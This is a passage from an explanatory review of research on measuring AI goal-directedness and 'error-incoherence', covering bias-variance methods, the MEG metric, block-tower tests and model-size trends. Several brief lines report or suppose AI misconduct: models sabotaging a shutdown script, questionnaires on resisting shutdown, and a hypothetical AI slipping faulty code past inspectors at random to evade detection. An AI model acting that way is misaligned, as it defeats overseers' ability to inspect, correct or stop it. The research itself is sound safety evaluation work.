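A commenter in that discussion raised a more basic objection to treating variation as incoherence, which is that the best strategy is sometimes random. Many games have a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing only their own) in which the players have to randomize.

Poker shows why. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. The player can bet $100 or check (not bet). The opponent can't tell which hand the player has. If the player bets, the opponent can fold or pay $100 to call, which wins $200 if the bet was a bluff.

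If the player bet on every worthless hand, the opponent could call every time and gain an average of 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50. If the player never bluffed, the opponent could fold to every bet, and the unbeatable hands would earn nothing beyond the pot. The player's best strategy is to bet on every unbeatable hand and on half of the worthless ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, and calling gains the opponent nothing on average, because ⅓ × $200 − ⅔ × $100 = 0.

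A perfect poker player dealt the same worthless hand 30 times would bet about 15 times. A researcher who had marked "check" as the correct answer would count those bets as errors and report an error-incoherence of about 0.5. A fair test would have to compare how often the player bluffs with the ideal frequency, or add up its winnings over many hands against good opponents.

This objection matters little for tests with one correct answer, such as most of those Hägele and colleagues ran, because a model gains nothing there by being unpredictable. It matters more in bargaining, security and other contests. An AI system trying to slip faulty code past inspectors might do so at random intervals, since a regular pattern would be easier to catch. Its behavior would vary between runs because it was pursuing a fixed goal well. The commenter also wanted variety from a model used for creative writing,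 where giving the same answer every time would be a fault.

Researchers can make the opposite mistake by requiring randomness where it doesn't matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's moves through a grid with those of an ideal policy that chooses with equal probability among equally good moves. An agent that always turns left where left and right are equally good would waste no steps, but its choices there would differ from the ideal policy's by about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured the share of moves that were optimal, and the same agent would get a perfect score on that measure.

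### Goal pursuit as predictability

Some researchers try to measure goal pursuit directly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when this helps us predict its behavior. The paper measures a system's goal-directedness by how much attributing a goal to it helps predict what it does.

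Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and can run either way. To test whether the mouse wants the cheese, they construct imaginary mice that want it but differ in how reliably they choose the better direction. Each imaginary mouse is as random as it can be while still getting the cheese as often as it does, so the model assumes nothing about it except its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the imaginary mouse chooses an action with a probability proportional to

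exp(β × expected utility of the action).

When β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it almost always chooses the better action. The researchers find the β that best predicts the real animal and compare its predictions with random guessing. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(action) − log(1/n) ) ],

where p(action) is the probability that the imaginary agent gives to the action the real one took, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the decisions. The E means an average over the real agent's behavior.

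Suppose the mouse runs toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best imaginary mouse also does so 80 percent of the time, and the average logarithm of its predictions is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and always avoiding the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident.

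MEG avoids the problem that any behavior maximizes some utility function, if researchers define the goal over the right things. Shah's twitching robot would get the maximum score if its own twitches counted as the goal, as would anything else that always acts the same way in the same situation. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. They would instead measure goal-directedness toward something the agent affects, such as the location of the cheese. But if researchers leave out what the agent is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

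Task difficulty also affects the score. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal from one square to as many as four and measured optimal policies for each version. MEG fell as the goal became easier to reach, even though the policies were optimal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. The maximum MEG also increases with the number of decisions and available actions, so comparing a weak system on short tasks with a strong one on long tasks would favor the strong one even if both performed perfectly.

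MEG only partly separates skill from goal pursuit. A clumsy mouse can score above zero, but it scores lower than a skilled mouse that wants the cheese just as much. The method also requires researchers to run different policies in the environment, and it may take too much computation in complicated settings. A related proposal, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), compares how likely a policy is to come from each of two procedures for generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. The score is the policy's probability under the more goal-directed procedure divided by its probability under the other. A policy with probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, respectively, scores 100.

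### Goal pursuit relative to skill

A system that builds a short tower may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may not have bothered to measure them properly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities. Their formula is

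goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

For example, suppose that stacking two random blocks gives a 15-centimeter tower on average. A skilled model could reach 17.4 centimeters but builds only 16.6, so it gains 1.6 of a possible 2.4 centimeters and scores 0.67. A model that is worse at measuring could reach 16.2 centimeters and does, so it scores 1. The less capable model scores higher because it pursued the goal more fully, even though its tower is shorter.

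The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, in a text-based world of three to five blocks. The first task was to build the tallest two-block tower, using a measuring tool whose errors were typically about 10 percent of a block's height. The researchers let the models measure each block as often as they liked and told them that repeated measurements would help. The second task was to plan how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, the models had to both plan and build those towers, with a 20 percent chance that the environment would replace an action with a random one and a 20 percent chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. The last task required both measuring and building.

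To estimate the best result a model's abilities allowed, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. For the task of building the tallest two-block tower, they asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights, picked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights and calculated the tower's true height.

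Most models performed below their own abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their scores.

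The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. The score did not closely follow how well they performed. This is mild evidence that skill and goal pursuit can vary independently, though eight models in one small environment can't establish a trend. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

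The researchers also tested persistence by making a tower of 15 blocks collapse partway through the task and recording whether the model rebuilt it. The results mostly matched the goal-directedness scores, except among the Gemini models. Another test counted how many measurements a model took before giving an estimate. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, so a high count could reflect a loop rather than persistence.

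A low score has other possible explanations. A model might not see how the parts of a task fit together, although the researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. Developers may also have trained it to be brief, in which case it could be stopping early to meet that goal. The score measures only commitment to the goal in the prompt, so a system secretly pursuing another goal could look merely unmotivated. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before acting, but left them out because these models often made up the environment's replies, so the results don't cover the kind of model that Hägele and colleagues studied.

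### Telling confusion from distraction

Arghal and colleagues extended the approach using GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it a complete text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time toward a goal. They chose complete maps partly because even leading language models often backtrack needlessly when shown only part of a grid, and it is hard to tell whether this comes from poor navigation or weak commitment to the goal.

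The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Weaker commitment to distant goals would produce much the same pattern. To check whether the agent was responding to irrelevant features, the researchers rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. These changes didn't alter the difficulty, and none had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance.

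A useless object affected the agent's behavior. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal in every run. With the door removed but the key left in place, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. It reached the goal in 98.9 percent of these runs, so a test that recorded only success would have missed nearly all of the distraction.

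The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct from the agent's internal activity where it represented itself and the goal. The reconstructed maps were coarse, but the agent's actions broadly fitted them. Two kinds of failure may look the same from behavior alone. If the agent walks away from the goal because its internal map puts the goal in the wrong place, its picture of the world is wrong, and a better map might be enough to fix the problem. If the map is accurate and the agent walks toward a useless key, the problem is in how it pursues the goal. Because Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, they couldn't determine whether either failure becomes rarer as models become more capable.

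## Bias and variance in model errors, and the effect of longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues measured coherence by whether a model that fails a task repeats the failure or does something else when it tries again. They ran each task many times, split the model's error into bias (the consistent part) and variance (the part that changes between runs), and found that variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the model reasoned for longer.

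### How the split works

Statisticians normally use the bias-variance split to judge a training method. They train a model many times, on different data or with different random seeds, and see how much its predictions change. Hägele and colleagues instead held the trained model fixed and measured how much its results varied between runs.

The coding tasks give the simplest version. Let y be 1 if the model's program passes a unit test (an automatic check of one thing the program should do) and 0 if it fails, and let ȳ be the average of y over all the runs. A single run falls short of a pass by

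1 − y = (1 − ȳ) + (ȳ − y).

The first bracket is the model's average shortfall, which is the same for every run. The second is the difference between the average and this run. Squaring both sides gives the squares of the two brackets plus a cross term, 2(1 − ȳ)(ȳ − y). The cross term disappears when we average over the runs, because runs above the average cancel out runs below it. This leaves

average of (1 − y)² = (1 − ȳ)² + average of (y − ȳ)²

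error = bias² + variance.

If p is the share of runs that pass, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Suppose a program has to pass three tests, and the model's pass rates on them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0:

| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
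| Total | 1.6 | 1.26 | 0.34 |

Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, or 0.34 ÷ 1.6 = 0.21. Averaging the ratios for the three tests would give 0.47, because the test that the model almost always passes would count as much as the one it never passes.

Hägele and colleagues don't put it this way, but for pass/fail tests the ratio has a simple meaning. If the model attempts each of the three tests ten times, it will fail about once on the first, five times on the second and ten times on the third, which makes 16 failures. Suppose it then tries again after every failure. On average it will turn 0.9 failures on the first test into passes, 2.5 on the second and none on the third. That is 3.4 out of 16, or 0.21 again. Error-incoherence is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen failure becomes a pass when the model reruns the test. In this example, rerunning would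 rescue about one failure in five. (In the actual experiments, the researchers averaged over the tests in each coding task first, so a single test counts for less in a task that has many.)

### The version for multiple-choice questions

For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses cross-entropy, which penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave the correct option. If f[c] is the probability that the model gives option c in one run, and y[c] is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, the error is

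average over runs of −Σ y[c] log f[c] = D(y ‖ f̄) + average over runs of D(f̄ ‖ f).

Hägele and colleagues omit the minus sign from their printed equation, and without it no error could be above zero. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first D term corresponds to squared bias, and the second is the variance. The central prediction, f̄, is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities over the runs, rescaled to sum to 1.

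Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in another. With natural logarithms, the errors are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. For each option, the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.3, which rescales to 0.5. The squared bias is −log 0.5 = 0.69, the variance is the remaining 0.51, and the error-incoherence is 0.42. A version based on squared differences, called the Brier score, gave similar results.

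The answer format strongly affects how much of a model's error counts as bias and how much as variance. A model might give each of two options a probability of 0.5 in every run. Its error of 0.69 is then all bias, because the answer never changes. If the same model has to name a single letter and picks at random, almost all its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues therefore asked the frontier models for the probability of each option, so that the answers could show uncertainty, and used these answers for their main results. They also ran the ordinary single-letter format and found the same pattern.

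A single letter amounts to a probability of 1 for one option and 0 for the rest. Since the logarithm of 0 is infinite, the researchers replaced the zeros with about 10⁻¹², which gives each wrong letter an error of about 27.6. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out how this affects the score. For one question, error-incoherence becomes roughly

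share of runs that depart from the most common answer ÷ share of runs that miss the correct answer.

When the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the score is about 1, no matter how rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running invented answers through the released code. A set with eight correct answers out of nine scored 1, the maximum, while a set with the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

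They find this counterintuitive and argue that it distorts comparisons between small and large models. The measure is partly defensible because it describes only what the failures are like, and one wrong answer in nine is not a repeated failure. But the single-letter version also gives a score of about 1 to a model that is right five times out of nine. Rerunning a failure would succeed 56 percent of the time for this model, compared with 89 percent for the model with one wrong answer in nine. Only the squared-error version reflects that difference.

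### Which models and tasks the researchers used

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now old.

Two of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU covers general knowledge. The researchers took 100 questions from each MMLU category, or 5,700 in total. Each model answered every question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from GitHub, the models worked as agents in a simple command-line environment. A run that reached 250 messages or one hour counted as having fixed nothing. The last group of tasks came from questionnaires about topics such as self-preservation and whether the model would accept changes to its training goals.

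The researchers checked whether 30 runs were enough by taking 100 runs of o3-mini on GPQA and repeatedly drawing smaller samples from them. The averages over the whole benchmark settled at around 30 runs. Estimates for individual questions didn't necessarily settle, because more runs kept producing rare answers. A score for one question is therefore less reliable than a score for a benchmark. This applies to the question about disconnection that Claude Sonnet 4 answered differently in almost every run, which the researchers picked as an example because it was among the most variable in the data.

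### Failures vary more where models reason for longer

Hägele and colleagues sorted each model's questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose with the number of actions the agent took, and also with the number of output tokens or reasoning tokens. The rise was steeper for some models than for others. On the coding tasks, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence at the start and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less.

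The researchers' claim that the pattern holds across all their tasks is too strong for the safety questionnaires. For the multiple-choice versions, they did not show the question sets that had no noticeable trend. They showed every set for the open-ended versions, where variance in the meaning of the answers increased with reasoning length, with a few exceptions.

They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, and error-incoherence again rose with the number of steps. But the software always picked the model's most likely token, so rerunning the same task would have produced the same path. The variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, so this is a weaker analogy for a language model that answers the same question in different ways.

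Models were also less accurate on questions where they reasoned for longer, so reasoning length is partly a measure of difficulty. But a model can make more mistakes without variance making up a larger share of its error. If a model passed every easy test 80 percent of the time and every hard test 30 percent of the time, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.3. A rise in error-incoherence means the model would avoid a larger share of its failures on long tasks by trying again.

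The same calculation helps answer the complaint about the single-letter format. Graham and colleagues showed that, over a whole benchmark, the ratio tends to rise with accuracy. In the length comparison, the ratio rises even though accuracy falls, so this flaw probably makes the trend look weaker than it is.

Errors in the benchmarks could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions correctly every time, but the official answers to five of them are wrong. The model appears to make the same five mistakes in every run, so its error-incoherence is 0. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that all the official answers were correct. If some were wrong, and these accounted for most of the apparent errors on easy questions, they would lower error-incoherence where reasoning is short and create part of the upward trend.

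### Longer and shorter attempts at the same question

To compare shorter and longer reasoning on the same questions, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. On SWE-bench Verified, they split the attempts at each task by the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although average accuracy was similar in both. Because each question contributes to both halves, its overall difficulty and any error in its official answer affect both.

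But the questions might still produce this pattern. Suppose a physics problem has four options. A few lines of algebra lead to A, which is correct, or to B if the solver forgets a factor of two. Reaching C or D takes a long calculation with several slips. Short attempts will then end in A or B, while long ones can end in any of the four. Any solver, including a human, would show the same pattern, so it wouldn't indicate that anything in the model becomes less consistent as it thinks.

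Long reasoning could also be a symptom of the trouble that makes answers vary, rather than the cause of the variation. A model that finds an answer quickly stops early, while one that is struggling keeps trying new approaches and may end up with a different answer each time. If long reasoning is only a symptom, an operator could still use it as a warning that a model might not give the same answer twice, but cutting the reasoning short wouldn't make the answer more reliable.

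Setting the reasoning length directly is a better test of cause and effect than comparing naturally short and long attempts. Companies let users set a reasoning budget, and Hägele and colleagues tried the low, medium and high settings for the OpenAI models and budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA. They also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and long attempts.

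If extra reasoning by itself made failures less consistent, larger reasoning budgets should have increased error-incoherence, but they didn't. The researchers think that larger budgets probably help a model backtrack and correct its mistakes, but they couldn't check this because the companies don't publish how the budgets work. They looked for signs of backtracking in Qwen3 by counting how often it wrote "Wait". On MMLU, error-incoherence was higher on questions where Qwen3 wrote the word more often, but there was no clear relationship on GPQA.

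There is some evidence that longer reasoning makes models less consistent. Hägele and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who made models think for longer by injecting extra tokens into their reasoning and found that the outputs became more variable. However, injected tokens might disrupt a train of thought in a way that a larger reasoning budget doesn't. The experiments are stronger evidence that long reasoning is a sign of inconsistent failures than that it causes them.

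### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling, the averaging of several answers, by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. For each group size, they compared ten groups that had no answers in common. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts for independent answers.

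Suppose the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3:

| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.09 |

No amount of averaging would bring the total error below 0.1. Averaging also can't be applied to answers such as computer programs. Someone with eight different programs from a coding agent would need another method, such as running them all and keeping the one that passes the most tests.

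### When a repeated error isn't a goal

Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the counterpart of systematic misalignment, the steady pursuit of a wrong objective. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias in what a model tends to do. This objection is strong for science questions, where a repeated mistake most likely comes from ignorance. It is weaker for the safety questionnaires, because a model that chose to resist shutdown in every run would be worrying whatever the reason.

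A member of the research team agreed with the critique that a broken model with one answer for everything would count as very coherent. But the team member replied that a rock, the critique's other example, has no score until someone defines what it is supposed to do. Another participant defended the measure, arguing that odd results for incapable systems matter less because the researchers wanted to know about highly capable ones. That defense fails if anyone draws a trend line from weak models to strong ones, because a weak model that always picks option A starts the line at very low incoherence, and almost any improvement will then look like growing incoherence.

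Bias can also come from the people who set the task. Hägele and colleagues divide it into two parts:

bias = (model's average behavior − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

If the shopkeeper trains a system only to lower the electricity bill, and it does so by switching off the freezers every night, all of its bias comes from the gap between the training objective and what the shopkeeper wanted. The researchers believe this gap was negligible in their tasks, where people want a correct answer or a working program, so their results apply to models with a well-chosen objective. They expect the gap to dominate the errors of very capable models when the objective is badly chosen, because the variance and the bias from failing to meet the training objective would both shrink toward zero.

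### From "incoherence" to "error-incoherence"

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that the share of error due to variance, originally named "incoherence", has little to do with being an incoherent reasoner. The commenter compared the name to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, in which a researcher invents a technical quantity, names it after a familiar human trait, and then announces discoveries about the trait.

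The team member who suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name also conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. In the revised online summary, Hägele and colleagues changed "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent." They also replaced a claim that variance dominates on complex tasks with one about long tasks, which is closer to what they measured. They now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

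In their conference abstract, Hägele and colleagues define "error incoherence" carefully, but they return to the old usage when they predict that the failures of more capable AIs will come with "more incoherent behavior". A reader who skips the definition could easily think this means the models will contradict themselves or abandon their goals, neither of which the ratio measures.

### Tests of newer models

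Researchers have since tested newer models with different measures, so their results bear on the original finding only indirectly. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked vision-language models to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colors. Each model saw 300 images three times. When a model failed on the same image in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, that much agreement is very unlikely to be chance. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can therefore still fail in largely systematic ways, at least in visual perception. But this result doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have made the failures more varied.

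Graham and colleagues questioned whether varied answers show incoherence. A coherent model may give conflicting answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. As an example of ambiguity, they cited an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a series of problems. Other researchers later found that the sabotage largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

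To rule out these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that were high-stakes or had an obviously better answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home. They put each question to 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into groups, separating two answers only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible for 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the three frontier models that Hägele and colleagues had tested. These results make it more plausible that some of the variation on the safety questionnaires came from unclear questions or forced choices. However, Graham and colleagues designed their test to count only glaring contradictions, and they don't claim that it proves these models coherent.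 They also switched reasoning off or set it to low, so they didn't test the effect of long reasoning.

Potash (2026) examined reasoning length in *Latent Coherence*. He gave seven models short sets of records and asked for several related probabilities in separate conversations. For example, a model might see a news source's past reports and judge how likely the source is to be careful, how likely a new claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it isn't, and how likely the claim is to be true overall. Suppose the model gives a 60 percent chance that the source is careful, and a 90 percent chance that the claim is true if it is and 50 percent if it isn't. The overall probability that the claim is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the model answers 0.65 when asked directly, its judgments are inconsistent.

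GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent. On average, their direct answers differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points, and they used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer. Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used between 4,400 and 7,200 tokens and were less consistent. This doesn't show that shorter reasoning makes models more consistent, because the models differ in too many other ways. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings and compared each model with itself. The gap between direct and calculated answers was no larger for the wordings that led a model to reason for longer.

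Potash also separated the mismatch that changed with the wording from the mismatch that persisted, much as Hägele and colleagues separated variance from bias. Gemini and GLM had the same average mismatch, and changes in wording affected both about equally. But the persistent part was 0.28 log-odds for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, on a scale where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when a probability is near 50 percent. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

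Comparing wordings of the same question resembles the median split, but Potash found no effect of length, while Hägele and colleagues found a large one. The difference could come from Potash's newer models, shorter tasks or different measure, which captures mismatches between probabilities rather than variation in wrong answers. Repeating the median split on the newer models, with at least 30 runs of the same GPQA questions and coding tasks, would show whether the original effect still holds.

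## How model size changes the consistency of errors

The hot mess hypothesis is about how AI systems change as they become more capable, so comparing short and long reasoning tests it only indirectly. Hägele and colleagues also gave models of different sizes the same questions and calculated error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) for each size. Larger models made fewer errors, and their remaining errors became either more or less consistent across runs, depending on how hard the questions were.

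### Easy and hard questions

The main comparison used the Qwen3 models on MMLU. The researchers divided the questions into equal groups by difficulty, which they measured by how long the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about each one. The smaller models tended to reason longest about the same questions, and accuracy was lowest on those questions. Human difficulty ratings were a poorer guide, since the frontier models reasoned for about as long on each of GPQA's three hardest categories.

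On the easiest questions, error incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They found a similar pattern on GPQA.

A model's error often shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time its size is multiplied by ten, and the study estimated this rate separately for bias and variance. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group of questions, while variance shrank quickly on easy questions but slowly on hard ones. Suppose squared bias and variance are both 0.2 on a set of hard questions, and each tenfold increase in size divides squared bias by 2 and variance by 1.5. After two increases, squared bias is 0.05 and variance is 0.089. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, has risen from 50 to 64 percent, even though the larger model is less erratic and its total error has fallen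 from 0.4 to 0.139.

Hägele and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. These aren't reasoning models, so the researchers had to prompt them to write out their thinking. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence again tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU.

A scoring rule may have contributed to the rise in these two families. When a model gave no readable answer, the researchers recorded an equal probability for every option. A model that never gave a readable answer would therefore get the same probabilities in every run, and its error-incoherence would be 0. If small models fail this way more often than large ones, some of the increase with size reflects better formatting. The researchers didn't need this substitute for Qwen3, so those results don't have this problem.

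Sorting the questions by the largest model's reasoning length may also have exaggerated the contrast between easy and hard groups. A model tends to have higher error-incoherence on questions it reasons about for longer. The hardest group therefore contains questions that were especially hard for the 32-billion-parameter model, and a smaller model may have struggled with a slightly different set. This would raise the largest model's error-incoherence in the hardest group and lower it in the easiest, which is the pattern the researchers found. The distortion is probably modest, since all the sizes reasoned longest about similar questions, but sorting by an unrelated model's reasoning length would be safer.

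### Size matters less than the question

The researchers also fitted a regression that predicts error-incoherence from model size and reasoning length. Reasoning length had a much stronger effect than model size. Their effects were easy to separate because larger models didn't reason for significantly longer or shorter than smaller ones.

Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. When they plotted error-incoherence on GPQA against reasoning length for each Qwen3 model, the lines nearly coincided across sizes, although the larger models answered more questions correctly. To predict how varied a model's failures will be, it is more useful to know which questions it faced than how large it is.

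This result somewhat supports *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, which argues that the link between long reasoning and varied answers may be a property of the questions. If so, models of every size should show about the same link, as the Qwen3 models did. The similarity isn't proof, because models from one family share much of their design and could also share a weakness that causes the link.

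### Why improvement can raise the ratio

Part of the difference between easy and hard questions follows from arithmetic. It is simplest to see with pass/fail scoring, where the error-incoherence of a single task equals its pass rate, p. For a group of tasks,

error-incoherence = Σ p(1 − p) ÷ Σ (1 − p),

which is an average of the pass rates in which tasks count for more if the model fails them more often.

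In a hypothetical example, a small and a large model each attempt ten hard tasks and ten easy ones. Both models fail the same easy task every time.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on each hard task | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Error-incoherence, hard group | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pass rates on the easy tasks | nine at 0.8, one at 0 | nine at 0.98, one at 0 |
| Error-incoherence, easy group | 0.51 | 0.15 |

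The large model does better on both groups, but its ratio rises on the hard tasks and falls on the easy ones. On the hard tasks, it sometimes succeeds where the small model almost always fails, so a rerun is more likely to turn a failure into a success. On the easy tasks, it makes almost no occasional slips, so about 85 percent of its remaining failures come from the one task it can never pass, perhaps because it lacks a fact or because the official answer is wrong.

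The same arithmetic can make variance shrink slowly on hard tasks. If the pass rate on a task rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as model size increases, squared bias falls from 0.36 to 0.16, but variance is 0.24 at both sizes. A researcher would see only bias improve, even though the model had become more likely to succeed.

The match between pass rate and error-incoherence is exact only for pass/fail scoring, and the size comparisons used multiple-choice questions. There the ratio also depends on how a model divides its wrong answers. Suppose a small model chooses the correct option in 10 percent of runs, one wrong option in 70 percent and another in 20 percent. A larger model chooses the same three options in 40, 35 and 25 percent of runs. The increase in error-incoherence depends on the scoring method:

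| Scoring method | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Squared error (Brier score) | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Cross-entropy with single-letter answers | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy gives the large model the maximum score because the correct option has become its most common answer. This matters for the size results because Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models for probabilities, while the Qwen3 models answered with a letter.

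Error-incoherence on multiple-choice questions can also change when accuracy doesn't. Under the squared-error version, a model that picks at random among four options has an error-incoherence of 0.5. A model that gets the right answer in a quarter of its runs but always picks the same wrong option in the rest has the same accuracy and an error-incoherence of 0.25. Accuracy therefore can't account for everything in the size results. Comparing large and small models on questions where they have similar accuracy would show how much of the difference accuracy leaves unexplained.

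### Larger models give steadier answers overall

Researchers who measure how often answers change, rather than what share of the error comes from those changes, tend to find that larger models are more consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on reworded questions from four datasets. The larger models were more accurate, and their answers changed less often with the wording. Letting the models reason at length improved both accuracy and consistency, but they still changed many answers.

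Rewording a question is different from rerunning it, but even when researchers only rerun it, a more capable system can give more consistent results and still have higher error-incoherence. In the earlier example, the weaker coding agent passes a check in 60 percent of runs and the better one passes it in 90 percent. Two runs of the weaker agent give different results 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48), compared with 18 percent for the better agent. But the better agent's error-incoherence is 0.9, versus 0.6 for the weaker one, because it fails less often and most of its remaining failures are flukes.

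Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from the original experiments and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to error-incoherence. They summarize Hägele and colleagues as claiming that coherence gets worse with model size, which is stronger than the original claim. But their reanalysis is a useful warning that error-incoherence could rise even as larger models become more likely to give the same answer when asked the same question again.

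### Small models trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also studied whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue any goal reliably. This is hard to study in language models because nobody knows exactly what goal, if any, they have learned. The researchers therefore trained small models on a task with a single known goal, reaching the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function.

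The bowl has four dimensions, and its height at a point x is

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

The lowest point is b, and the matrix A determines how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The researchers gave A a condition number of 50, so the bowl curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. A two-dimensional version would be a long, narrow valley. If the height is ½(50x² + y²), a point one unit from the bottom along x has a height of 25, compared with 0.5 for a point one unit away along y.

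An ordinary computer program descended the bowl by steepest descent, in steps of fixed length 0.005. The researchers recorded 20,000 paths, each 4,096 steps long and starting from a random point. They wrote every position and step as a string of digits and trained transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the program's next step from its current position. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

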